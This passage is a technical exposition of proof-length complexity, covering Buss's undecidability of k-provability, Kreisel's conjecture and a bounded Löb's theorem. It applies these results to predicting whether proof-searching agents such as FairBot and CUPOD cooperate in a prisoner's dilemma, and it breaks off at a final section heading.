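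(6, 2)′, (3, 1), (3, 1)′, (0, 0), (0, 0)′

The equation requires this to be the original table with (6, 2)′ in front. If the substitution skipped a letter, that letter would have a prime on only one side, and the two sides wouldn't match. Another equation fixes the order of the letters.

By Matiyasevich's theorem, for every recursively enumerable set X there is a polynomial equation that contains n and has a solution in the natural numbers exactly when n is in X. With addition and multiplication available, one can translate this equation into a finite list of partial substitution equations. The number n needs to appear only once in the list, for example in β(0//a) = S^n 0, which forces β to be S^n a if β represents a number.

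### A formula with a shorter proof if the equations have a solution

Buss turns the list of equations into a formula that is always provable, but has a slightly shorter proof if the equations have a solution. Each equation β(ρ//a) = σ gets its own relation symbol P and a disjunction of six parts:

P(σ, ρ) ∨ P(β, a) ∨ P(z₁, b₁) ∨ P(z₂, b₂) ∨ P(z₃, b₃) ∨ P(z₄, b₄)

The whole formula means that if all these disjunctions hold for all values of the β's and z's, then for each P, some x and y satisfy P(x, y). This is true because whichever part of a disjunction holds provides an example.

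The first step in a proof is to choose terms for the β's and z's. For one equation, the direct way to continue is to treat the six parts separately. Each part takes an axiom and two quantifier steps to reach ∃y∃x P(x, y), which makes 18 sequents, and joining them takes another 5, for a total of 23.

There is a shortcut if the chosen terms solve the equation. Take β(Sa//a) = Sβ and choose SSa for β and SSb₁ to SSb₄ for the z's. The six parts are then

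P(SSSa, Sa), P(SSa, a), P(SSb₁, b₁), P(SSb₂, b₂), P(SSb₃, b₃), P(SSb₄, b₄)

All six have the form P(SSy, y), so we can derive ∃y P(SSy, y) from each with an axiom and one quantifier step. That makes 12 sequents. Joining the cases takes 5 more, and deriving ∃y∃x P(x, y) from ∃y P(SSy, y) takes another 5, including one cut. The total is 22, one fewer than before.

If the proof chose 0 for β, the first two parts would be P(S0, Sa) and P(0, a). They have no common form, because the first argument would have to be 0 when y is a and S0 when y is Sa. The proof then couldn't use the shortcut.

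The four parts with z's play no role in the equation and are there only to make the shortcut shorter than the direct proof. With just the first two parts, the direct proof would take 7 sequents and the shortcut 10. With five parts, the two would be equally long, so six is the smallest number of parts for which the shortcut is shorter.

Proving a list of e equations with u unknowns also takes steps for the quantifiers over the β's and z's and for the connectives between the disjunctions. The complete proof has u + 30e − 2 sequents if it treats every equation directly and u + 29e − 2 if the shortcut works for all of them. Buss sets the budget k to the smaller number.

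The sum 2 + 3 is a small example. Three equations ensure that the unknowns represent numbers, two express addition, and three set β₁ to 2, β₂ to 3 and β₃ to n. With eight equations and three unknowns, k is 3 + 232 − 2 = 233. An agent with a budget of 233 sequents and this formula as its target cooperates if n is 5 and defects otherwise. The halting agent works the same way, but its equations describe a polynomial for which no algorithm can always determine whether a solution exists.

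### Why no other proof is short enough

We must still show that every proof within the budget contains a solution, however the proof is arranged. Buss does this with the logical flow graph, which traces each part of a formula through a proof. Its points are the occurrences of formulas and their parts. Its edges connect each occurrence to the matching one in the next line. Edges also connect the two sides of an axiom A ⇒ A and the two copies of a formula that a cut removes.

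Each of the six parts of a disjunction must have a path to the formula ∃y∃x P(x, y) on the other side of the implication. If a part had no such path, the proof would never use it, and the final sequent would stay valid even if the disjunction were replaced with something trivially true. But then nothing would guarantee that P holds for some x and y.

The six paths end at the same place, so they must merge somewhere, and the number of sequents depends on where. The counts leave out the five steps that join the cases:

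- If the paths merge after both quantifiers are in place, each path needs at least three sequents of its own, which makes 18.
- If they merge when the formula has the form ∃y P(…, y), each path needs two, and all six share another five, which makes 17.
- If they merge before there is a quantifier for y, the second arguments must already be equal. They start out different, so at least five paths have to change theirs. Each change takes four sequents, because the proof has to introduce a quantifier and remove it again, which makes 20.

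A proof within the budget can use only 17 steps for each equation, so each of the six parts must become the same formula, ∃y P(τ(y), y), in one quantifier step. Gius (2019) explains why this gives a solution in *Die Unentscheidbarkeit der k-Beweisbarkeit*. The chosen β must be τ(a), and σ must be τ(ρ), so replacing some of the a's in β with ρ produces σ. The budget also allows only one choice of term for each unknown, so the same terms solve all the equations.

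Buss shows that a proof can't save sequents by handling two equations at once, with both relation symbols inside one formula, because combining and separating them takes more sequents than it saves. He also states the equations so that the term replacing a is never a itself. Without this condition, two of the six parts could have the same second argument, and the count would fail.

### One line makes the difference

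The count shows that every proof of A(S^n 0) has at least k sequents. Baaz and Zach point out in *Algorithmic Structuring of Cut-free Proofs* that if X is not empty, there is always a proof with k + 1 sequents. This proof uses the terms that solve the equations for r, where r can be any number in X. These terms satisfy every equation except the one that sets the input to n, and treating that equation directly adds one sequent.

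The action of the halting agent therefore depends on its budget as follows:

| Budget | Program n halts | Program n runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| k − 1 or less | defects | defects |
| k | cooperates | defects |
| k + 1 or more | cooperates | cooperates |

The agent is unpredictable only when its budget is exactly k. An overseer who added one line to the budget would know that the agent cooperates on every input. This is not a general remedy, since k + 1 may be the difficult budget for some other formula.

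The proof with k + 1 sequents uses the same terms for every n, except for the numeral S^n 0 in the target, so its size grows only in proportion to n. Proofs with k sequents can be enormously larger, and no computable function of n bounds their size. If one did, we could decide whether program n halts by searching all the k-sequent proofs up to that size.

Baaz and Zach study whether a sequent with a proof of some length also has a proof of at most some smaller length. They conclude that no algorithm can answer this for every proof in LK. Even a predictor who has a proof with k + 1 lines can't always find out whether an agent with a budget of k lines will find a proof. But they note that the problem is decidable if the final sequent contains only function symbols with one argument. That is why Buss's theorem requires a function symbol with two.

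### The hard cases have proofs

Every formula A(S^n 0) is provable, including those on which the agent defects. In LK, the predictions that no algorithm can settle are always about provable targets, because Krajíček and Pudlák's size bounds let a predictor handle every unprovable target.

The bounds come from removing the cuts from a k-line proof. If the target has m symbols, the cut-free proof has at most L lines, where L is a tower of twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), of height about m + c·k for some constant c.

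In these results, proof length is the number of lines in tree form, but the results also apply to agents that count distinct sequents. A proof with k distinct sequents can be written as a tree with fewer than 2^k lines, so the predictor can use 2^k in place of k.

Farmer's method can check whether the target has a cut-free proof with at most L lines. If there is no such proof, the agent takes its default action. If there is one, k lines may still be too few to prove the target.

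If the agent takes its default action but this check can't establish that, the shortest proof of the target must have more than k lines but no more than L. That range is finite but extremely large. A tower of only five twos has 19,729 digits, and the formula for 2 + 3 has more than 300 symbols, so its tower is more than 300 twos high. Krajíček and Pudlák asked whether a fixed number of exponentials is enough to bound the size of the smallest proof, and Pudlák still listed the question as open in 1998. A better bound would shorten the search but wouldn't make k-provability decidable.

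Buss had hoped to prove undecidability with a gap wider than one line, by showing that no algorithm can distinguish formulas with a proof of at most n lines from formulas with no proof of at most 2n lines. Such a result would probably be easier to carry over to other proof systems, since translating a proof can easily change its length by more than one line. But the gap can't be wider than the tower. If it were, the three-step procedure would settle every case, because any formula with a proof of at most L lines would also have one of at most n lines.

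### Undecidable skeletons

An agent could also be unpredictable if it accepted only proofs with one particular skeleton. *Reconstruction of a proof by its scheme* (Orevkov, 1987) sketched a result of this kind. For every recursively enumerable set X, Krajíček and Pudlák give a skeleton such that, for suitable A and P, the sequent A ⇒ A, P(S^n 0) has a proof with that skeleton exactly when n is in X. If X is undecidable, no algorithm can tell for every n whether such a proof exists.

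Their skeletons enforce equations through the contraction rule, which merges two copies of a formula into one, so the two formulas at a contraction must be identical. To make a term v the result of substituting u for a in r, the skeleton derives P(r) ∨ P(a) and P(v) ∨ P(u), introduces ∃y in each, and contracts the results. Both must then be ∃y (P(r(y)) ∨ P(y)), where r(y) is r with y in place of a, so v must be r(u). Additional steps ensure that the substitution replaces every a.

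This result is weaker than Buss's because it does not cover proofs with other skeletons, such as the two-line proof by weakening. Buss needed the flow graph and the careful counting to exclude every alternative proof within the budget.

Baaz and Zach rank the three problems by difficulty. An algorithm that decided, for every skeleton, which sequents have a proof with that skeleton would also decide k-provability, since there are only finitely many skeletons to check. An algorithm for k-provability would also decide whether a given proof can be shortened to a given length. The reverse does not always hold. For example, in a system that takes every valid formula of first-order logic as an axiom, any proof can be shortened to one line, but k-provability is undecidable because validity is undecidable.

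### How much depends on the rules of LK

Adding equality to LK doesn't make prediction possible. An equality axiom can change the terms in an atomic formula, which would disrupt the step count. Buss prevents this by replacing each P(…) with (…((P(…) ∧ ⊤) ∧ ⊤) … ∧ ⊤), where ⊤ is some valid formula and the number of ⊤'s equals the budget. Reaching the atomic formula then uses up the whole budget. This works only because LK's equality axioms apply to atomic formulas alone, though Buss thinks k-provability probably remains undecidable with more general equality axioms. He left open whether every formula without an equality sign that has a k-line proof using equality also has a k-line proof without it.

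The quantifier rules matter more. Buss's proof requires each quantifier step in LK to add or remove a single quantifier. If one step could add both ∃y and ∃x, the direct treatment of an equation would take 17 sequents instead of 23, and the shortcut would no longer save any sequents.

Baaz and Zach examine a version of LK in which one step can introduce a whole block of quantifiers of the same kind. They restrict cuts to purely universal or purely existential formulas, which are formulas with only ∀'s or only ∃'s. Buss's short proofs satisfy this restriction. Their results under it are as follows:

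| Quantifiers per step | Can a proof reuse lines? | Is k-provability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| one | yes or no | no |
| a block | yes | no |
| a block | no (tree form) | yes |

With blocks, the predictor has to solve semi-unification problems, in which a substitution must make one expression an instance of another, rather than identical to it. No algorithm solves all such problems, but every solvable one has a most general solution, which is not true of second-order unification problems. For proofs in tree form, the problems that arise are simple enough for an algorithm to solve them all.

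The halting agent has no counterpart in the block system, even when proofs can reuse lines. Baaz and Zach show that if a target contains a numeral S^n 0, a given skeleton can prove it for every n from some point on, for a single n, or for none. A budget of k lines allows only finitely many skeletons, so an agent with a fixed formula and a fixed k either cooperates on finitely many inputs or defects on finitely many. A finite list of exceptions is therefore enough to predict any one such agent on every input, but no algorithm can find the right list for every formula and budget.

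## Predicting the agent on every input at once

An overseer often wants one guarantee that covers every input instead of a separate prediction for each. Suppose an agent has a fixed formula A(x) and a fixed budget of k proof steps. On input n, it cooperates if A(S^n 0), or A(n) for short, has a proof within the budget, and otherwise it defects. If the inputs on which it cooperates form a simple pattern, the overseer can work out that pattern once and use it to predict the agent on every input.

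With a budget of k symbols, the agent cooperates on only finitely many inputs, because the numeral for n makes the target longer than k symbols once n is large enough. A step budget allows far more patterns of cooperation, and how many depends on the proof system.

### Periodic patterns in PA*

In PA*, which replaces + and · with the relations Add and Mul, Parikh's method turns the question of whether A(n) has a k-line proof into a question about sums of unknown whole numbers. If we leave n as a variable, the same method gives a formula of Presburger arithmetic that is true for exactly the inputs on which the agent cooperates.

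Presburger's decision method rewrites any such formula as a combination of comparisons, such as 3x + 2 < x + 20, and statements about remainders, such as "x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3". If x is the only variable, each comparison has a fixed truth value once x is large enough. (The example is false from x = 9 onwards.) After that, only the remainders matter, and they repeat. The pattern is therefore eventually periodic, so there are numbers N and m such that the agent acts the same way on n and n + m whenever n is at least N. A table with N + m entries predicts the agent on every input, and the predictor can compute it from A and k.

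For example, let the target on input n be ∃y. Add(y, y, S^n 0), which means that n is even. If n is odd, the target is false and the agent defects, whatever its budget. If n is 2p, there is a proof along these lines:

1. Add(S^p 0, 0, S^p 0), because x + 0 = x
2. Add(S^p 0, x, S^p x) → Add(S^p 0, Sx, S^p Sx), because x + Sy = Sz if x + y = z
3. ∀x. Add(S^p 0, x, S^p x), by induction from lines 1 and 2
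4. Add(S^p 0, S^p 0, S^(2p) 0), with S^p 0 for x
5. ∃y. Add(y, y, S^(2p) 0), from line 4

In line 2, the axiom about successors gives S(S^p x), and the induction needs S^p(Sx). These are the same string, p + 1 successor signs followed by x, so the proof needs no extra steps to get from one to the other. Written out in full, the proof takes about 20 lines in a typical axiomatic system, however large p is. An agent with a budget of 30 lines therefore cooperates on exactly the even numbers, and its table has two entries.

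Other patterns start irregularly. Suppose the equations for some target reduce to n = 4 + 6u + 9v, where u and v are unknown. The agent then cooperates on 4, 10, 13, 16, 19 and so on. It defects on 7 because 3 is not a sum of sixes and nines, though every larger multiple of 3 is. The table needs eleven entries, for inputs 0 to 10. For a larger input, the predictor subtracts 3 until it reaches 8, 9 or 10.

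An overseer can also ask whether the agent ever defects, or whether two agents ever act differently on the same input. Both are questions in Presburger arithmetic, so an algorithm can answer them.

Some patterns of cooperation are impossible in PA*. Let the target be "n is a square", written ∃y. Mul(y, y, S^n 0). The agent can cooperate only on squares, because the target is false for every other input. The gaps between squares keep growing, so no infinite set of squares is eventually periodic. The agent therefore cooperates on only finitely many inputs, whatever its budget.

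### Richardson's converse and patterns in other systems

Daniel Richardson proved the converse of Parikh's result. For every set definable in Presburger arithmetic, there are a formula A(x) and a number k such that A(n) has a proof of at most k steps exactly when n is in the set. Every eventually periodic set is definable in Presburger arithmetic, so each is the pattern of some agent.

Richardson's theorem does not depend on how one formalises arithmetic or, within reason, on how one measures proof complexity. Standard PA therefore allows at least the same patterns as PA*, and may allow others. *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle* (Hrubeš, 2008) mentions the related open problem of finding a formula that is true of infinitely many numbers, but not of all the numbers in any infinite arithmetic sequence, and whose true instances all have proofs within the same fixed number of steps.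 The formula "n is a square" would be an example if standard PA could prove it within a fixed number of steps for every square n.

By Buss's theorem, every recursively enumerable set is the pattern of some agent in LK. For example, one agent cooperates on input n if program n halts, and another cooperates on exactly the squares. No table can cover all of these patterns.

Without the cut rule, LK allows only very simple patterns. Suppose a sequent containing A(S^n 0) has a cut-free proof of k lines, and n is greater than k times the length of the sequent with a variable in place of the numeral. Krajíček and Pudlák show that a proof with the same skeleton then exists for the sequent with S^m x in place of S^n 0, for some m below n. Since x can be any number, the agent also cooperates on every input from m onwards.

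A single test is therefore enough for all large inputs. If the budget is 50 lines and the sequent with the variable has 200 symbols, the limit is 10,000. If the agent cooperates on 10,001, it cooperates on every larger input, and the same holds for defecting.

Proofs with cuts also generalise if n is large enough, but the general proof may have more than k lines. The overseer then learns that A(n) is provable for all large n, but not whether the agent will find the proofs within its budget.

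### Kreisel's conjecture

The logician Georg Kreisel conjectured that success within a fixed budget always has a general reason:

If there is a number k such that PA proves A(n) in at most k steps for every n, then PA proves ∀x. A(x).

The condition that one budget is enough for every n is essential. Let A(n) be the sentence "n is not the code number of a PA proof of 0 = S0". If PA is consistent, it proves each instance, since one can write out a run of the proof checker on n as a proof. But ∀x. A(x) states that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. Kreisel's conjecture therefore implies that no fixed number of steps is enough for all of these proofs. It also implies that an agent with this target defects on infinitely many inputs, however large its budget. If it defected on only finitely many, a large enough budget would cover those as well.

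The conjecture would let an overseer infer from an agent's success on every input that PA proves a general theorem. For example, let A(n) mean "the opponent cooperates in round n". If the agent cooperates in every round on a fixed budget, then PA would prove that the opponent always cooperates. Anyone could check such a proof, whereas no number of test rounds could establish that the opponent always cooperates.

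Conversely, if ∀x. A(x) has a proof of m lines, then every A(n) has one of m + 2 lines, by instantiation and modus ponens. An agent with a budget of at least m + 2 lines therefore cooperates on every input. But Kreisel's conjecture doesn't limit m. The overseer may find a general proof of a million lines and still not know whether an agent with a budget of 50 lines always cooperates.

In *Some results on the length of proofs*, Parikh proved the conjecture for PA*. One can derive it from the method of prediction in three steps:

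1. Suppose the agent cooperates on every input. The Presburger formula for its pattern is then true of every number, and PA* can prove this, because Presburger arithmetic proves every true sentence in its language.
2. PA* can also prove that this formula describes the agent's pattern. It therefore proves that A(n) has a k-line proof for every n.
3. Parikh's bound on connectives limits the complexity of the formulas in these proofs. PA* can't prove that all its theorems are true, but it can prove this for theorems whose proofs stay below a fixed complexity. It therefore proves ∀x. A(x).

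### How small changes to the axioms affect the conjecture

According to Hrubeš, the conjecture also holds if + is a function symbol and only multiplication is a relation. It is open when both + and · are function symbols, as in standard PA, and false if a function symbol for subtraction is then added.

This last result is from Hrubeš (2007), *Theories very close to PA where Kreisel's Conjecture is false*. The added axiom is that x − y = z if x = y + z, or if x < y and z = 0. Subtraction doesn't allow any new theorems about addition and multiplication, because it is definable from addition. But it lets proofs use more terms, which changes what can be proved in a fixed number of steps. Hrubeš gives three other counterexamples: a theory of the integers, PA with a predicate for "x is a natural number", and PA with a new function symbol q about which nothing is assumed.

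A short proof of A(n) can use the particular structure of n even when n is huge, contrary to the usual intuition in favour of the conjecture. The proof for even numbers, for example, works for 1,000,000 but not for 1,000,001. With enough function symbols, a bounded number of steps also suffices to prove that any given square is a square.

The intuition is correct for one axiomatisation of PA. Hrubeš replaces induction with the minimality principle, which states that if some number satisfies a formula, then there is a smallest such number, and he uses a finite list of axioms for equality. The conjecture holds in this system, called PAM, and still holds after adding any finite number of function symbols and axioms. It therefore holds for PAM with subtraction, although it fails for PA with subtraction.

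Hrubeš gives every term in a proof a new name and keeps only the equations between names that the axioms require. Proofs with a bounded number of steps produce only finitely many sets of equations, so two different inputs must share one. The shared equations can at most show that the numeral has the form S^j b, where j is fixed and b can be any number. A proof with these equations then works for every number from j onwards.

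This tells the overseer more than Kreisel's conjecture would. If an agent that searches in PAM cooperates on infinitely many inputs, then A(x) is true of every large enough x. The agent whose target is "n is even" therefore cooperates on only finitely many inputs in PAM, whatever its budget. The induction in the earlier proof worked because S^p(Sx) and S(S^p x) are the same string. The minimality principle only replaces one variable with another, so it doesn't allow the same shortcut. If Richardson's theorem covers PAM too, some other formula still makes an agent cooperate on exactly the even numbers. That formula would have to be true of all large enough numbers but have proofs that fit within the budget only for the even ones.

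*The Kreisel length-of-proof problem* proves the conjecture for the usual formulations of PA if one removes the instantiation schema. The logic must then build up in steps either the formula to be instantiated or the term to be substituted. The known results are as follows:

| Version of arithmetic | Is Kreisel's conjecture true? |
|---|---|
| PA* (+ and · as relations) | yes |
| PA with + as a function and · as a relation | yes |
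| PA with instantiation built up in steps | yes |
| PAM, with any finite number of extra symbols and axioms | yes |
| PA with + and · as functions | open |
| PA with subtraction | no |
| PA with an arbitrary extra function q | no |

In 1988, Krajíček and Pudlák reported that Matthias Baaz had announced a full proof of the conjecture, but no full proof has appeared. The online encyclopedia MathWorld credits Baaz with a special case, which Baaz and Pudlák published in 1993. That case uses the minimality principle only for formulas stating that some number passes a computable test. Santos still described the conjecture as open in 2023, and nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation since.

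An overseer who wants to rely on the conjecture should therefore choose a system for which someone has proved it, and check again after adding any function symbol to the agent's language.

### A guarantee from finitely many tests

Kreisel also proposed a sharper conjecture for systems related to PA*. For each formula A(x) and each budget, there should be numbers N and M such that, if n is at least N and A(n) has a proof within the budget, then for some m no greater than M, the system proves A(x) for every x that leaves the same remainder as n when divided by m. In the example of even numbers, m is 2, and if the system has a proof within the budget for one large even number, it also proves a general theorem about all even numbers.

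Krajíček and Pudlák explain how the original conjecture follows. If M is 3, the agent only has to cooperate on six consecutive inputs, N to N + 5. Each success gives a theorem about all numbers that leave the same remainder as that input when divided by one of 1, 2 or 3. Every number leaves the same remainder as one of the six inputs when divided by 6, and therefore also when divided by 1, 2 or 3, so the six theorems together prove ∀x. A(x). For larger M, the same argument needs M! tests, which is 3,628,800 when M is 10.

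An overseer who knew N and M could thus use finitely many tests to get a guarantee for every input, though the proof might again be longer than the agent's budget allows. The sharper conjecture is true for LK with finitely many axioms, but Hrubeš suggests a counterexample to it in the same paper as his four theories.

### Bounding the size of proofs instead of the number of steps

One might hope for a similar guarantee when the agent's budget depends on its target. *Variants of Kreisel's Conjecture on a New Notion of Provability* (Santos and Kahle, 2021) replaces the fixed number of steps with a computable function h. A sentence with code number m is then provable within the budget if it has a proof with code number at most h(m). The adapted conjecture is that if every A(n) is provable within this budget, then the theory proves ∀x. A(x).

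This version is false, even for standard PA. The counterexample uses the sentence A(n) from above, "n is not the code number of a PA proof of 0 = S0". Assume that PA is consistent. Each A(n) then has a proof, so a program can search for the one with the smallest code number. Let h return this number for each A(n), and 0 for every other sentence. Then h is computable and every A(n) has a proof within the budget, but PA can't prove ∀x. A(x). ∎

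An agent with this budget cooperates on every input, and a predictor who assumes that PA is consistent can know this in advance, although no general theorem in PA explains it. The counterexample doesn't refute Kreisel's own conjecture, because the number of proof steps h allows can grow with n.

Santos and Kahle write that it is not known whether the counterexample still works if h must be primitive recursive, which roughly means that a program can compute h using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. For PA, it does still work. A primitive recursive function of n bounds the length of the checker's run on n, and another bounds the length of the PA proof that records the run. Taking h to be a primitive recursive bound on that proof's code number gives the same counterexample.

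A weaker guarantee holds for primitive recursive h. It applies to formulas A(x) stating that every number passes some computable test, and it requires PA to prove that every A(n) has a proof within the budget. Santos and Kahle show that PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent then proves ∀x. A(x). If A(n) were false for some n, some number would fail the test, and PA could prove this by carrying out the computation. PA would then prove both A(n) and its negation, contradicting the assumption.

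## Predicting agents that search for proofs about each other

The predictor can see that FairBot_k's target sentence is true when the opponent is CooperateBot, and only has to check whether a proof fits within the budget. But when two proof-searching agents play each other, each one's target is a claim about what the other's search will find, so the predictor can't tell whether either target is true without already knowing what the agents do.

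In the simplest case, FairBot_k, which has a budget of k symbols, plays against a copy of itself. Both copies search for a proof of "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If a proof of at most k symbols exists, both find it and cooperate, so the sentence is true. Otherwise, both defect and the sentence is false. Both outcomes are self-consistent, and in practice exhaustive search can determine which one occurs only for very small k.

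### Why the regress argument fails

Most people predict mutual defection. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected the search to fail, even after five minutes of discussion.

The usual reasoning is that the first agent must prove that the second cooperates, which requires proving that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates, and so on. The complete proof would be infinitely long, so both searches would run out of budget and both agents would defect.

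FairBot_k's action doesn't depend on what FairBot_j does for any smaller j, so it can't be predicted by working up from smaller budgets, as some people try to do and as one might in a repeated game. Only one of the two outcomes can happen, because the program is deterministic and always halts, so people who conclude that both are possible are also mistaken.

A proof of cooperation can start from a general fact about the programs, namely that if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both agents will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem turns this fact into a proof that they do cooperate. Such a proof doesn't have to follow the two searches through every level, so the regress argument doesn't rule it out.

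### Löb's theorem

Write □p for the sentence "p is provable in PA". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any sentence p:

If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □p → p only for sentences p that it can prove anyway, even though □p → p just means that p is true if PA proves it. For example, if PA proved "if 0 = S0 is provable, then 0 = S0", it would also prove 0 = S0. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

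Levine applies Löb's theorem to two FairBots with no limit on their searches. Let p be "both FairBots cooperate". PA can prove from their code that if p has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates. PA therefore proves □p → p, so by Löb's theorem it also proves p, and both FairBots cooperate.

### The bounded version

FairBot_k needs a version of the theorem that keeps track of length. Write □_k p for "p has a proof of at most k symbols". Critch proves the following for a proof system S, a formula p(k) and a computable function f that grows fast enough:

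If S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

The system S must be able to represent every computable function, write a number k in about lg k symbols (lg is the logarithm to base 2), and use abbreviations. How fast f has to grow depends on how many symbols S needs to verify a proof. Suppose that whenever a sentence has a proof of at most a symbols, S can prove that it does in at most E(a) symbols. Then f(k) must outgrow E(c · lg k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for provers designed to make proofs easy to check, in which case f only has to outgrow lg k.

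The proof uses another function g, which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). If f(k) = k and E is linear, g(k) = √k will do. For a budget of a million symbols, lg k is then about 20 and g(k) is 1,000. The main moves are:

1. Construct a formula ψ(k) that refers to itself. It is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". One proof of this equivalence covers every k, so its length is fixed.
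2. Pass from a general statement to a particular k. If the general proof has N symbols, the particular case takes at most 2N + lg k symbols, plus a constant. Most of the extra cost is for writing k.
3. Combine two proofs by modus ponens. Proofs of A → B and A with a and b symbols give a proof of B with a + b symbols, plus a constant.
4. Check a proof inside S. If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then S can prove that it has one, in at most E(g(k)) symbols.
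5. Suppose that ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols. By moves 1 to 4, p(k) has a proof of about g(k) + E(g(k)) + lg k symbols. For large k this is less than f(k), so p(k) follows from the hypothesis of the theorem. S has now shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). But that is what ψ(k) states, so S has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
6. This general proof of ψ(k) has a fixed length. By move 2, each particular ψ(k) has a proof whose length is roughly a constant plus lg k, which is less than g(k) for large k. The condition in ψ(k) is therefore satisfied, and p(k) follows. ∎

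For FairBot_k, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. S can prove from the code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate. The theorem then implies that they cooperate for every k above k̂.

Critch shows that FairBot_m and FairBot_n cooperate even when they aren't identical, provided that m and n are both large enough and each agent increases its budget with the length of its opponent's code. The same holds for any two agents that provably cooperate whenever a proof of the opponent's cooperation fits within such a budget. A predictor can therefore apply the result to programs written by different people in different languages.

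### An unknown threshold and a missing condition

Critch's theorem gives no value for k̂, so a predictor who knows only that k is a million can't tell whether the theorem applies. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of p might need, given a k-symbol proof of □p → p. An explicit polynomial bound for one standard system would give the predictor a usable number. As a first step, Levine suggests running bounded searches in a weak system and tabulating the smallest k at which two given agents cooperate.

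The theorem also requires S to be able to prove that f(k) eventually exceeds the lengths in question, because moves 5 and 6 take place inside S. The following counterexample shows that the theorem can fail when this is true but S can't prove it.

Let p(k) be "no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = S0". Define f(k) as k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough. S can also prove the theorem's hypothesis: if p(k) is false, then f(k) is 0, and no sentence has a proof of 0 symbols. The theorem would then imply that S proves p(k) for all large k. But that amounts to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. ∎

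Requiring S itself to prove the inequalities between f, g and E repairs the argument. This appears to be the "internal domination" that Levine wants established for a specific system before using the repaired argument to calculate k̂. The result for FairBot_k still holds, because f(k) = k and S can prove the inequalities for ordinary choices of g and E.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises that result in Lean. Its proof system is PA with compact numerals and two extra constants for the actions C and D. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, and Lean's kernel checked every theorem.

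Duclaux and colleagues prove that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough, rather than assuming that E is linear. This suffices for the theorem because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of lg k, but it reveals little about realistic budgets. If checking took exactly (lg k)^16 symbols, it would take more than k symbols until k reached about 3.5 × 10^32, though the real number may be far lower.

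The argument also assumes that the agent searches every proof within its budget. A prover that uses heuristics might miss the proof, and then S can't verify that the agent cooperates whenever a proof exists. Critch and colleagues still expect their results to apply to such provers, and they conjecture that two FairBots with heuristic search could cooperate on an ordinary home computer.

### CUPOD and the mixed matchups

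CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues show by the same argument that, for large k, it defects against its own copy, even though it seems friendlier than FairBot_k. If "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy" has a short enough proof, both copies find it and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof exists.

Critch and colleagues left three matchups between different agents open. Duclaux and colleagues have since settled two of them for their own proof system.

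The first is FairBot_k against CUPOD(k). FairBot_k searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that FairBot_k defects. Exchanging C and D everywhere turns each program into the other, and each target sentence into the other. A proof of one target becomes an equally long proof of the other, so the searches either both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed in a sound system, because CUPOD(k) would then defect even though FairBot_k had proved that CUPOD(k) cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot_k defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates for every k.

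Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome but noted that the proof checker might not treat C and D alike. Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem with an axiom stating that one of the two action constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The argument also works for a budget of k lines, since exchanging two symbols doesn't change the number of lines either.

The second matchup is FairBot_k against DIMCID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, so the statement DIMCID(k) tries to prove is trivially true and also has a short proof, and DIMCID(k) defects. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID(k) therefore defects against every opponent once k is large enough. FairBot_k can't prove that DIMCID(k) cooperates, so it defects too. The same argument shows that Critch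 and colleagues were wrong to give mutual cooperation as the outcome of DIMCID(k) against CooperateBot.

The third, CUPOD(k) against CIMCIC(k), is still open for large k. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". There are three possibilities:

- CIMCIC(k) finds its proof, and both cooperate.
- CIMCIC(k) finds no proof, but CUPOD(k) proves that CIMCIC(k) defects, and both defect.
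- Both searches fail, so CUPOD(k) cooperates and CIMCIC(k) defects.

### Proving that a search fails

The third matchup is difficult because one agent may need to prove, within k symbols, that the other's k-symbol search finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues give a simpler example, CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent is literally CUPOD(k). Against FairBot_k its search fails, so it cooperates. FairBot_k would cooperate too if it could prove within its budget that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But that proof has to show that the false sentence "FairBot_k is CUPOD(k)" has no k-symbol proof.

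A proof of what an agent will do can be longer than any proof the agent's search covers. Consider a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, but any proof that it defects must be longer than k symbols.

What FairBot_k does against CupodTrollBot depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that S needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and a polynomial in n is known to be enough. It is not known whether about n symbols are enough. If they aren't, FairBot_k defects against CupodTrollBot.

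The same question arises for PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a bounded budget exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. Their version defects against CooperateBot. When it plays FairBot_k or a copy of itself, both agents cooperate if the necessary proof of failure fits within the budget, and both defect otherwise.

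A predictor who is told only that k is large should answer "unknown" in these cases. For a specific small k, exhaustive search still gives the answer.

### Why one fixed budget is not enough

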